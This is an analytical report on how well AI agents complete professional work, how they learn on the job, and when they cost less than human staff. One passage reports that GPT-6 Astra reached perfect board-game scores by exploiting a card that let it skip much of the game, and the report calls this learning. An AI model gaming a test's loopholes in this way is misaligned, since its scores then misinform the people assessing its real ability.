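How much agents can finish depends mostly on the kind of work. Human graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71 percent of comparisons on GDPval but only 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both results come from the same model and human graders, so neither AI judges nor a newer model can explain the difference. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Mazeika and colleagues, who created the Remote Labor Index, describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The Remote Labor Index projects took people more than twice as long as those in earlier comparable tests and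 often required specialist design software.

Partial credit can also raise an agent's score a lot. Suppose each task has ten requirements, the client insists on all of them, and an agent has an 82 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The agent would meet 82 percent of requirements on average but complete only about 14 percent of tasks (0.82^10 ≈ 0.14).

| Average share of requirements met | Tasks completed, 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
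|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1% | Almost none |
| 82% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Requirements in real tasks are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a brief will fail several together, so more tasks will have no failures than the table suggests. Some requirements are also much harder than others, which has the opposite effect. If every task includes one requirement that no model can meet, the agent will complete no tasks, however high its average score. Epoch's results look closer to this second case. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models scored points on easier items, such as suggesting promising research directions, and lost them on harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment someone could run.

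The table also suggests that acceptance rates could rise abruptly. Raising the share of requirements an agent meets from 65 to 82 percent adds 13 percentage points to its completion rate on a ten-part task, while raising it from 82 to 95 percent adds 46. Even if an employer sees agents fail nearly every assignment, useful ones may not be many years away.

Most of these tests also give the agent the information it needs. Mazeika and colleagues got each brief and its files from the professional who had done the job, so that they would contain enough information, and excluded projects that required talking to the client. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that tests of this type will track AI's usefulness but are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The scores mostly don't measure how well an agent can track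 down missing information, as a bookkeeper must do to find out which of two contradictory invoices is right.

Automatic grading probably raises some scores, by an amount that depends on the work. AI judges did badly on the Remote Labor Index because they had to inspect 3D models and videos. In banking or law, an AI judge can often compare a written answer with an expert's criteria. OpenAI found that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. Dividing APEX-Agents scores by two or three to correct for an AI judge would therefore be wrong. Automatic scores are probably better for comparing models than for deciding how much work to delegate.

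### Tests made by companies that sell training data

Mercor has a commercial interest in its results because it sells the kind of expert-made material that can raise a model's score on tests like its own. *OfficeTown* (2026) simulates professional organizations and turns their work into test tasks and training data. It reports that training on this data improved models' performance on tests made by other people. Such training may teach real office skills, habits that test designers reward, or both, and a higher score isn't enough to tell which.

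Mercor itself provides evidence that familiar tests overstate what models can do. It added new questions to BrowseComp, a public test of how well models find obscure information online. Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6 percent on the original and 73 percent on the extended version, while Opus 5.5 fell from 88.5 to 60.5 percent. The new questions may be harder, but the two models were almost level on the original and more than 12 points apart on the extended version, so the original also failed to show a difference between them. APEX-Agents could have a similar weakness because Mercor has made its tasks publicly downloadable, whereas the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

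A company's business model doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because Scale AI, which also sells training data, helped make the test with the lowest scores. A data seller can gain as easily from showing that models still need better data as from showing that they have improved. More useful questions are whether developers could have trained on the tasks and whether anyone outside the company checked the grading.

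The best model differs from test to test. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx in November, but that same month Hong found it 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work. On APEX-Agents, Sonnet 5.5 beat Fable 5.1. An employer who picks an agent from a general ranking could easily choose the wrong one for the job.

### The closest thing to an employer's acceptance rate

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring this, because its graders judge work as an employer would and give no credit for nearly finished work. Its 16 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share of complete projects that agents could finish on their own in design, 3D modeling, architecture, video and similar fields, as of July 2026. A small animation studio, for example, could expect Fable 5 to finish a minority of its commissions without help. The figure is an average, and the rate is probably higher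 for logos and sound effects than for technical drawings.

The standard is also strict, because an agent's work had to be at least as good as the samples the freelancers sold, which they were presumably proud of. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes have failed too, so a typical professional might score well below 100 percent. The agents also got no comments from the client, who might have asked for better prongs on the ring and then accepted it. But employers also need people for work that the index excludes, such as dealing with customers or waiting weeks to see whether a change to a website brought in more visitors.

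OpenAI's in-house figures are more relevant to software and AI research. In October, its agents finished between a third and a half of several-hour tasks without help. The tasks were real requests from staff, but an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and few employers have OpenAI's tools or staff as skilled at instructing agents.

Banking, law and consulting have no comparable figure. The APEX-Agents score of about 75 percent is best treated as an optimistic estimate of how agents perform on well-defined assignments with the documents attached. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of an analyst's work. For open-ended research, Epoch's results suggest that employers would have to correct nearly everything except routine pieces such as simple charts.

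Employers of bookkeepers have the least evidence to judge by. The 62 percent result on Mercor's accounting test is for the right kind of work, but nobody has published the share of an agent's monthly accounts that business owners would accept without redoing them. That share could be much lower than 62 percent, because one wrong entry can make the accounts wrong for every month that follows. It could also be higher for a small business with simple books, whose bookkeeper rarely does work as complicated as the tasks in a test for professional accountants.

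## Can agents acquire the context and unwritten knowledge a job needs?

Agents can learn a useful amount within a day's work, and they are better at it than they were at the start of 2026. But nobody has shown that they can learn what a good employee learns in six months. A clerk who has kept a builder's accounts for two years might know that one supplier tends to bill twice for the same delivery, that the owner wants to hear about any payment over $5,000, and that one longtime customer is allowed to pay a month late without a reminder.

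Skeptics argue that much of an employee's value comes from months of learning a firm's people, habits and past mistakes. People never write most of this down, because they don't think to or can't put it into words. Using an AI model doesn't change it, so an agent starts every assignment without this background unless somebody supplies it again. Tests with complete instructions remove that handicap, so skeptics conclude that good scores on them overstate what an agent would be worth in a job.

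### Polanyi, Autor and Patel

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell". As IEET, a technology ethics think tank, summarizes the idea, human ability depends largely on skills and rules that people follow without being aware of them. For example, most people can recognize a friend's face but can't explain how.

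David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, used what he called Polanyi's paradox to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers replaced people in routine calculation and record-keeping but not in work that needed judgment, persuasion or common sense. One way around the paradox, Autor wrote, was to let machines infer the rules from examples.

Language models have since learned unwritten rules from huge numbers of examples. Nobody wrote down the rules for a tactful payment reminder, yet a model can write one because it has learned from other letters. Machines can therefore sometimes acquire knowledge that people can't state. This is harder when the knowledge has left few examples, as is often the case with a single firm's habits.

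Patel applied the argument to AI agents in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his show and rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things, learned what his audience liked and improved, while the models stayed the same. He compared instructing the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one only written instructions to play from.

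Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this in a comment on the essay but doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. He thought agents at the time failed at most useful work because they were confused or bad at acting independently. He also thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On his account, AI models differ from people in degree, because they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing.

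### Keeping the whole history in view

An agent can store experience in two places. One is the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and the other is everything the surrounding software keeps, such as notes and past conversations. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, writes this as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the parameters, s for what the software keeps, e for the new experience and U for the method of learning. Most methods in use today leave θ alone and change only s.

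The simplest of them keeps the full record in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account as it writes. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, which is only about four weeks of a person's working thoughts at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute.

A model's context window can hold exact wording, examples and corrections. Patel found that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its suggestions became good a few paragraphs later, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces older material with a summary (called compaction). Patel complained that after compaction, Anthropic's coding agent would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

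Longer context windows do help. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave agents 12 hours for each of several difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored four to six points higher out of 100 with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, even though it could keep notes in files in both cases.

However, a bigger context window does not always help. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and try to improve. When the software compacted the history at 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the window was nearly full, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower.

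### Notes, memory files and company records

Agents can keep information between sessions in notes and memory files. The agent, or software that runs alongside it, writes down facts and lessons and later puts them back into the context window. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, this can preserve a user's preferences, turn records of past work into reusable procedures and let several agents share the background to a project. The notes leave out anything the agent failed to notice and can preserve its mistakes.

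Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much such methods help. They ran each agent on a series of related problems twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent. In one series, agents answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that had cryptic labels and listed some prices in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the names and formats changed, so agents had to discard part of what they had learned.

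| What the agent kept | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A history that its coding software compacts | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Its own notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Extracted memories, with the most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | Not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | Not tested | 8.6% |

No dedicated memory system clearly beat keeping the full history, though Mem0 matched it. The comparison favors full histories because each series had only a few dozen problems, a much shorter record than two years of bookkeeping would produce. Stored experience often made agents worse, which is more worrying for employers. Agents drew false general rules from a few cases and held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

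*The Agent's First Day* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated workplace. Agents received feedback on one day's tasks, then did the same kinds of tasks with different details the next day. The feedback helped on hard tasks but hurt on easy ones, and GPT-4o's overall score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared in January, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

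Newer models take better notes. In July, Generality Labs, a firm that audits AI tests, reviewed Epoch AI's board game and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that chose which strategy notes to carry forward as it played unfamiliar games. It recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had made up, and its notes were more precise than those of other models.

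Retrieval software searches a company's emails, documents and databases for passages related to a request and adds them to the agent's context window. It can draw on far more material than any window could hold, but it can't find what nobody recorded. A search is also only useful if the agent recognizes there is something to look for.

The software company Sentry uses both methods in an agent called Junior, according to *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), which describes a talk by Sentry's co-founder David Cramer. One shared memory stores information permanently, and the software adds relevant parts to every prompt. Before starting a task, Junior checks whether anyone else has worked on it and reads the related conversations. Cramer said Junior's biggest breakthrough was answering employees' questions about how Sentry's products work, which it does by reading the code. Code suits retrieval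 unusually well because it completely records what a program does, whereas a contractor's ledger doesn't record why the owner tolerates a customer who pays late.

### Training on the firm's own data

Further training changes the model's parameters. A firm could collect examples of its employees' work, along with their corrections, and train a copy of a model to produce similar results. This is the method closest to how a person develops a skill, because it can capture a style or a sense of judgment that nobody could write down. It is less suited to facts that soon change. Researchers have known since 1989 that training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before.

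Patel objected that this is nothing like how his editors improved, since nobody had to design a training program for each part of their job. Greenblatt replied that simple further training, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve the podcast tasks Patel had described, and that no company had yet made this easy to use.

The main tests of 2026 can't settle their disagreement. Asawa and colleagues didn't evaluate methods that change a model's parameters, and *Continual Learning Exam* kept parameters fixed for every agent. Poor results on these tests are therefore evidence against notes and long histories as a substitute for learning on the job, but they provide little evidence about how far training could go.

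### Practice in simulated workplaces

Before releasing a model to customers, AI companies also train it in imitation workplaces. Suppliers build practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheet tasks, and the model tries them until it does well. Patel took this as a sign of weakness in a later essay, reposted on a forum as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

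Practice can still teach skills that carry over to other work. Duffy (2026), who co-founded a company that trains AI on games, reports that training a model on the strategy game Diplomacy improved its scores on customer support and industrial operations tests. He has an obvious interest in that result, but negotiation practice plausibly helps with customers. A simulation can't teach a particular firm's habits unless its designers already know them, and they may not if those habits are unwritten.

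### How much is background worth?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from human programmers. In their original work on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues compared METR's regular programmers with outside contractors on a handful of the organization's own coding problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors were capable professionals, so much of the difference probably came from the regular programmers' familiarity with the code. No comparable study seems to have tested an agent against both new and experienced employees in an office job, or with and without a firm's background material.

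A board game can serve as a rough substitute for a job. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), researchers gave models an experienced player's written advice on strategy and tactics. The models achieved 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, but remained far below the expert's 20. A later, more detailed guide helped more. Still, the models couldn't apply all the advice, and even in ordinary play they kept taking damage that an expert would have prevented.

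ByteDance tested whether an agent benefits from its own experience by giving Opus 4.8 17 tasks, to be done either in one continuous 12-hour run or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs scored 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. So the agent did learn from its earlier work, and its higher score wasn't just due to having more chances to get lucky.

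But it needed a lot of feedback. In one run that ByteDance examined closely, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions for grading in 12 hours, and only 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. An employee preparing a building firm's monthly accounts can't expect the owner to grade 224 drafts, and has to learn from a few remarks, some of them vague. Greenblatt thought models were worst at this kind of learning.

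### A deadline nobody asked about

A test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how missing context can be confused with poor judgment. A client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but Anna will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale falls through and she has to wait.

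In all five attempts, GPT-6 Astra correctly told Anna that both dates would work but didn't mention the deadline. Claude Opus mentioned it every time. The rule is public and Anna had supplied the date she moved out, so mentioning the deadline required no private or unwritten knowledge, but it did require the initiative to tell her something she hadn't asked about. Opus's answers show that a model can do this without having worked with the client before.

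Another assignment depends more on context. The client, an industrial silo-services company, assumes that it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe taxes there. An experienced bookkeeper would already know where the crews go, while an agent has to suspect that the client is wrong and look through the files.

Agents rarely passed an assignment, which required meeting at least 95 percent of its criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8 percent, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6 percent and Opus 5.5 at 9.2 percent. These differences are small. If each model attempted all 50 assignments five times, the three models passed 27, 24 and 23 of their 250 attempts.

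Surge sells training data, and Contrary Research lists expert-written datasets, grading and model evaluation among Surge's services, so Surge has the same kind of commercial interest in its results as Mercor and Scale AI. The condo example is easy to check against the tax rules, but the pass rates depend on criteria that Surge's own experts wrote. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has built a test of a related skill, in which the agent can get some of the facts in each case only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right questions.

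### What one agent learns, others can copy

A company has to train each new employee separately, and it loses much of what they know when they leave. Patel had doubts about current models, but he expected AI to have a great advantage here once it could learn on the job, because copies of a model could pool what they learned.

Agents could make up for slow learning by pooling experience across copies. Suppose a tax notice reaches each small business once every ten years. A bookkeeper with 20 clients sees two a year, while copies of an agent that together serve 20,000 clients see 2,000. Even if the agent needed a hundred times as many examples as the bookkeeper, it would learn to handle the notice in a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo described a version of this in his comment on Patel's essay. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer retrains its model every week and later every day, on more and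 more data from the jobs the model does.

That works for problems many firms share, but it helps much less with one owner's habits, because other clients' books contain no examples of them. Clients may also refuse to let an agent use what it learns from their accounts on a competitor's. Even within a single company, some work may be off limits to an agent, as at Sentry, which keeps highly confidential work away from Junior. Errors also spread as easily as good lessons, so one wrong rule about sales tax could enter thousands of sets of accounts at once.

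Sharing everything can also remove a useful check. At the event where Cramer spoke, the software developer Clement Pang said that agents reviewing code often found a better option when they had not seen the discussion behind the code.

Patel has also argued that this advantage is unlikely to give any one company a runaway lead. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected AI companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 and to take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level, with competitors catching up during that time. He has since shortened his overall forecasts considerably.

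A new firm built around agents can avoid part of the problem by writing down its decisions and routing every client's question through a system that records it. An established firm would have to document habits that its staff have built up over years and may not know they have.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap is closing for things an agent can learn by trying, checking the result and trying again. When Epoch AI launched its board game test in July 2026, scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. Epoch later began comparing models that had played eight practice games with models that had played none, and at first practice made no difference or lowered scores. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more of the 21 objectives in one setting, and helped other leading models complete two or three more.

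GPT-6 Astra went further and got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI. It did so by exploiting one card, which Epoch AI then banned because it let players skip much of the game. The best human player had found the same trick, and finding such a shortcut is a form of learning.

Likewise, ByteDance found that on 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the amount they improved in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

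Good employees are often still improving after months, but both tests suggest that agents' learning levels off early. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials because the extra practice made little difference. On ByteDance's full set of tasks, Opus 4.8 reached 39 points in its first two hours and 51 after twelve, but gained less than half a point in the last two.

*Continual Learning Exam* is more like a career, but its results are harder to interpret. It has 120 sequences of five assignments in 89 professional roles. In one, the agent reviews an upgrade to a chip design, diagnoses a bug, patches it, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier work at each step. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed the first assignment in 86 percent of sequences but completed all five in only 23 percent, even with feedback and a second try. The agent could be failing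 to build on experience, but the low completion rate could also reflect the difficulty of passing five assignments in a row. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete 24 percent of the sequences (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with agents whose memory is wiped between assignments, which the study proposes but did not run.

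Researchers have only recently begun to measure this kind of learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five tests in its review of the field, and three of them date from this year. None of the studies described here kept an agent in one job for months and compared it with a fresh copy of the same model. Until one does, the progress since July is a good reason to expect agents to pick up a new client's software and procedures within days. It is much weaker evidence that they will learn which late payer the owner wants left alone, since they may get only one chance to find out.

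## When does an agent cost less than the person it replaces?

An agent can save an employer money even if the employer rejects most of its work. If checking an eight-hour task takes an hour, the agent may need to succeed only about one time in six to save money. But a firm that wants agents to do most of its work needs them to succeed well over half the time, because people have to redo whatever fails. The hours people spend checking and redoing work usually matter more than the price of computing.

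### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI (Roodman 2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75 percent on a difficult science exam at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

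The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability, until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline when it compared the posted prices of models across the market with their capability, instead of following the cheapest model at each level. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40 percent a year, though the data were consistent with anything from 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from companies selling better models at similar prices.

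Zhu's data do not establish that the cost of a completed task has fallen. That is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure, because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

An employer's spending per task depends on which model the task needs. A bookkeeping practice that uses agents only to read receipts can keep switching to cheaper models that do this well enough, and its costs could fall about as fast as Roodman found. If it wants an agent to close the yearly accounts, it will probably keep buying the best model available. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running frontier-level models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price per token fell. Agents also cost more when they think for longer or check their own work, and Fable 5's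 budget on the Remote Labor Index was five times that of the first agents.

A shortage of computing power could also raise prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If that continues, the price of using large models may rise while most customers move to smaller ones. Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that capacity to run agents is growing faster than that, but still less than half as fast as demand.

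### What does an hour of an agent's work cost?

An agent's hourly cost ranges from a few dollars or less to about $50, depending on the model, but it is a poor measure of value for money because agents work much faster than people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared costs on 220 tasks from OpenAI's test of professional work. The experts needed an average of 404 minutes a task, which cost $361 at typical wages. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much, which works out at about four and a half minutes and 76 cents a task. That is roughly $10 for an hour of the model's time, but 11 cents for each hour the expert would have worked.

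Newer agents can be cheap too. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same 220 tasks. Each task cost about $2 at published hardware rental prices, so the figure doesn't depend on an AI company selling below cost.

The most capable models cost far more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced by the end of 2027 could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices if a fifth of their capacity served paying customers. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the same chips could run 30 million to 60 million copies of Fable 5 at once. If the revenue range refers to Fable 5, as the close match between the two ranges suggests, each copy would bring in about $50 per hour of use. Running an agent for three hours would then cost about $150.

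Some employers already spend on this scale. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, or $37.50 an hour over an eight-hour day. These engineers still have their jobs, so Apple pays for the tokens on top of their wages.

Current prices could also be artificially low. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so subsidies may explain part of the price decline. Epoch AI guessed in May that OpenAI kept about half of what customers paid for its GPT models after paying to run them. If so, list prices cover the computing a task uses, but not necessarily the research and training behind the model.

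### Could there be enough agents to staff many firms?

There could be enough AI agents for a great many firms, but probably not enough of the best ones for every firm that might want them. Li and Bye started with projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, whose scarcity limits the production of AI chips. They estimated how many chips this memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once, which gave roughly 30 million to 170 million agents using leading models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

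The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, so each would need between a sixtieth and a thirtieth of the hardware that a Fable 5 agent needs.

AI companies will also need the chips for training and other purposes. If a fifth of the capacity ran Fable 5 for customers, it would support 6 million to 12 million agents working around the clock, for as many hours in total as about 25 million to 50 million full-time employees. That is at least 15 times the number of bookkeeping clerks in the United States, and enough for 600,000 firms with ten agents each. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to prevent the first mostly-agent firms from appearing, although it could make the best agents expensive if firms everywhere wanted them at once. Delays in building data centers could also leave some of the chips idle.

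Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number at about 7 million, but adds that this doesn't mean 7 million people are about to lose their jobs, because people can do many tasks that AI systems can't do with any amount of computing. Li and Bye say that demand may also fall short, leaving a glut of agents.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose a bookkeeping practice has to decide whether to let an agent prepare a contractor's monthly accounts. Five numbers determine whether that would save money:

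- h, the hours a person needs for the task
- w, the person's hourly cost
- c, the cost of one attempt by the agent
- r, the hours a person needs to review the attempt
- p, the acceptance rate, or the share of attempts that pass review

Without the agent, the task costs wh. With the agent, the practice pays for the attempt and the review every time, and for a person to redo the work whenever it fails review. The agent pays if

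c + wr + (1 − p)wh < wh

The accepted share of the work, worth pwh, must therefore exceed the cost of computing and review:

p > (c + wr)/(wh) = c/(wh) + r/h

If the accounts take a person eight hours at $60 an hour, they cost $480. If an agent's attempt costs $20 and takes an hour to review, each attempt costs $80, and the agent costs less on average once its acceptance rate exceeds 80/480, or 17 percent. If review takes two hours, the threshold is 29 percent.

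Cheaper computing lowers only the first term, c/(wh). If the agent were free, the threshold would still be r/h, or 12.5 percent with one hour of review and 25 percent with two. With one hour of review, a 13-fold fall in the cost of computing would lower the threshold from 17 to 13 percent, while halving the review time instead would lower it to 10 percent.

GDPval data show how much review reduces the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, about 27 percent of the time needed to do the task. Review cost $86 and doing the task cost $361, so a model had to win about 24 percent of comparisons with a professional before using it saved money. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent, so using it would have raised costs. GPT-5 won 39 percent, but the cost of review and of redoing rejected work cut its price advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold,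 a saving of about 15 percent.

Those figures probably understate what an employer could save. The review times come from each grader's first look at a task, and an employee who checks similar work every week would get faster. The standard was also high, because GPT-5's work had to beat a professional's. When other experts looked at its failures, they rated only about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic and most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. An employer who needed only usable work might have accepted about 82 percent of GPT-5's work, which would have cut costs by more than half.

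Trying again after a failure does not change the threshold. Each attempt costs c + wr and has a chance p of saving wh, so if one attempt is worth making, so is another. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that repeated attempts would raise GPT-5's cost advantage from 1.18 to 1.63 and increase GPT-4o's cost disadvantage. That assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. But Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, so an employer should expect less from a second attempt.

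Agents have a harder time saving money on projects in the Remote Labor Index because freelancers are cheap. The median project cost $200. If clients accept 16 percent of an agent's projects, each attempt saves an average of $32 in freelancer fees, so computing and review together have to cost less than that. An agent that spent Fable 5's full budget of $150 would lose money on a typical project.

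### Why a mostly-agent firm needs much better agents

An agent can be worth using long before it noticeably reduces the need for staff. At the break-even success rate of 17 percent, people still spend an hour reviewing each task and redo 83 percent of them, so they spend an average of 7.7 hours on a task instead of 8. A practice with 100 employees would still need 96 of them.

The human time left per task is

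r + (1 − p)h

Agents do most of the work only if this is less than half of h, which requires

p > 0.5 + r/h

In the bookkeeping example, the threshold is 62.5 percent, almost four times the break-even rate. The threshold does not depend on the cost of computing, so falling computing prices cannot help a firm meet it.

The table shows the human hours and total cost for the same eight-hour task. One pair of columns assumes an hour of review, and the other assumes 24 minutes, or 5 percent of the working time.

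| Acceptance rate | Human hours, 1-hour review | Cost | Human hours, 24-minute review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7.7 | $483 | 7.1 | $447 |
| 40% | 5.8 | $368 | 5.2 | $332 |
| 62.5% | 4.0 | $260 | 3.4 | $224 |
| 80% | 2.6 | $176 | 2.0 | $140 |
| 95% | 1.4 | $104 | 0.8 | $68 |
| 100% | 1.0 | $80 | 0.4 | $44 |

To cut human time to a tenth, the practice would need a 95 percent acceptance rate and a review of 24 minutes. If the review took an hour, even a perfect agent would not be enough, because the review alone would take an eighth of the original time. A founder who hopes to run the practice with three people instead of thirty therefore needs a faster way to check the accounts, however good the agents become.

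Given GDPval's review times, agents would need an acceptance rate of 77 percent to halve the hours people spend on the work. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 71 percent at the end of 2025, which would have left people with about 56 percent of their original hours. Later models have probably passed 77 percent on GDPval's tasks, which come with full instructions. In July, agents were far below that rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

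A practice can improve its results by giving agents only the work they are good at, but this does little to reduce staffing. Suppose that agents' work is accepted 90 percent of the time on half the tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. Delegating everything costs an average of $320 a task, and delegating only the first half costs $304. People still do 61 percent of the original hours, because they do all of the second half themselves. A new firm can do better by selling only the services that agents do well and turning away other business.

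### Mistakes that review misses

So far, the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every serious mistake. If a fraction e of attempts contain a mistake that gets past review, and each one costs L on average, the agent has to cover that too:

p > (c + wr + eL)/(wh)

People also make mistakes, so e should count only the additional ones the agent makes. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred leads to an extra $5,000 loss, such as a penalty for a late tax filing. That adds $50 a task and raises the break-even in the bookkeeping example from 17 to 27 percent. If the average loss were $40,000, the break-even would reach 100 percent and the agent would never save money.

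It is plausible that an agent would do serious damage in about one task in a hundred. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures on GDPval, or just under 2 percent of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed half of those, almost one task in a hundred would do serious damage. Patwardhan and colleagues left these losses out of their savings estimates and acknowledged that they can be disproportionately large in some fields. The rate for current models could be much lower.

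Faster review can therefore cost more than it saves. A bookkeeper who spends 24 minutes reviewing the accounts instead of an hour saves $36, but is more likely to miss a van repair recorded as the purchase of a van. If each such mistake costs $5,000, the shorter review saves money only if it misses no more than 7 extra mistakes per 1,000 tasks.

When agents are reliable enough, the practice can stop reviewing some of their work. At a 95 percent acceptance rate, skipping the review saves $60 of checking and an average of $24 of redoing. But every failure then gets through, so skipping it saves money only if the average failure costs less than $1,680. At 99 percent, that limit rises to about $6,500. The practice could reasonably leave routine invoices unchecked while reviewing every tax return.

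Software can do some checks at almost no cost, such as confirming that a bank reconciliation balances. Asking another agent to judge the work is riskier, because the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient.

### Competing with people who use AI

A mostly-agent practice would compete for clients with practices whose bookkeepers also use AI, which makes its advantage much smaller. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2's work on GDPval tasks with that of experts working alone and experts using AI. The experts using AI took about 23 percent less time than those working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as the unassisted work. The net value of an average task was about $72 when GLM 5.2 was compared with experts working alone, but about $22 when it was compared with experts using AI.

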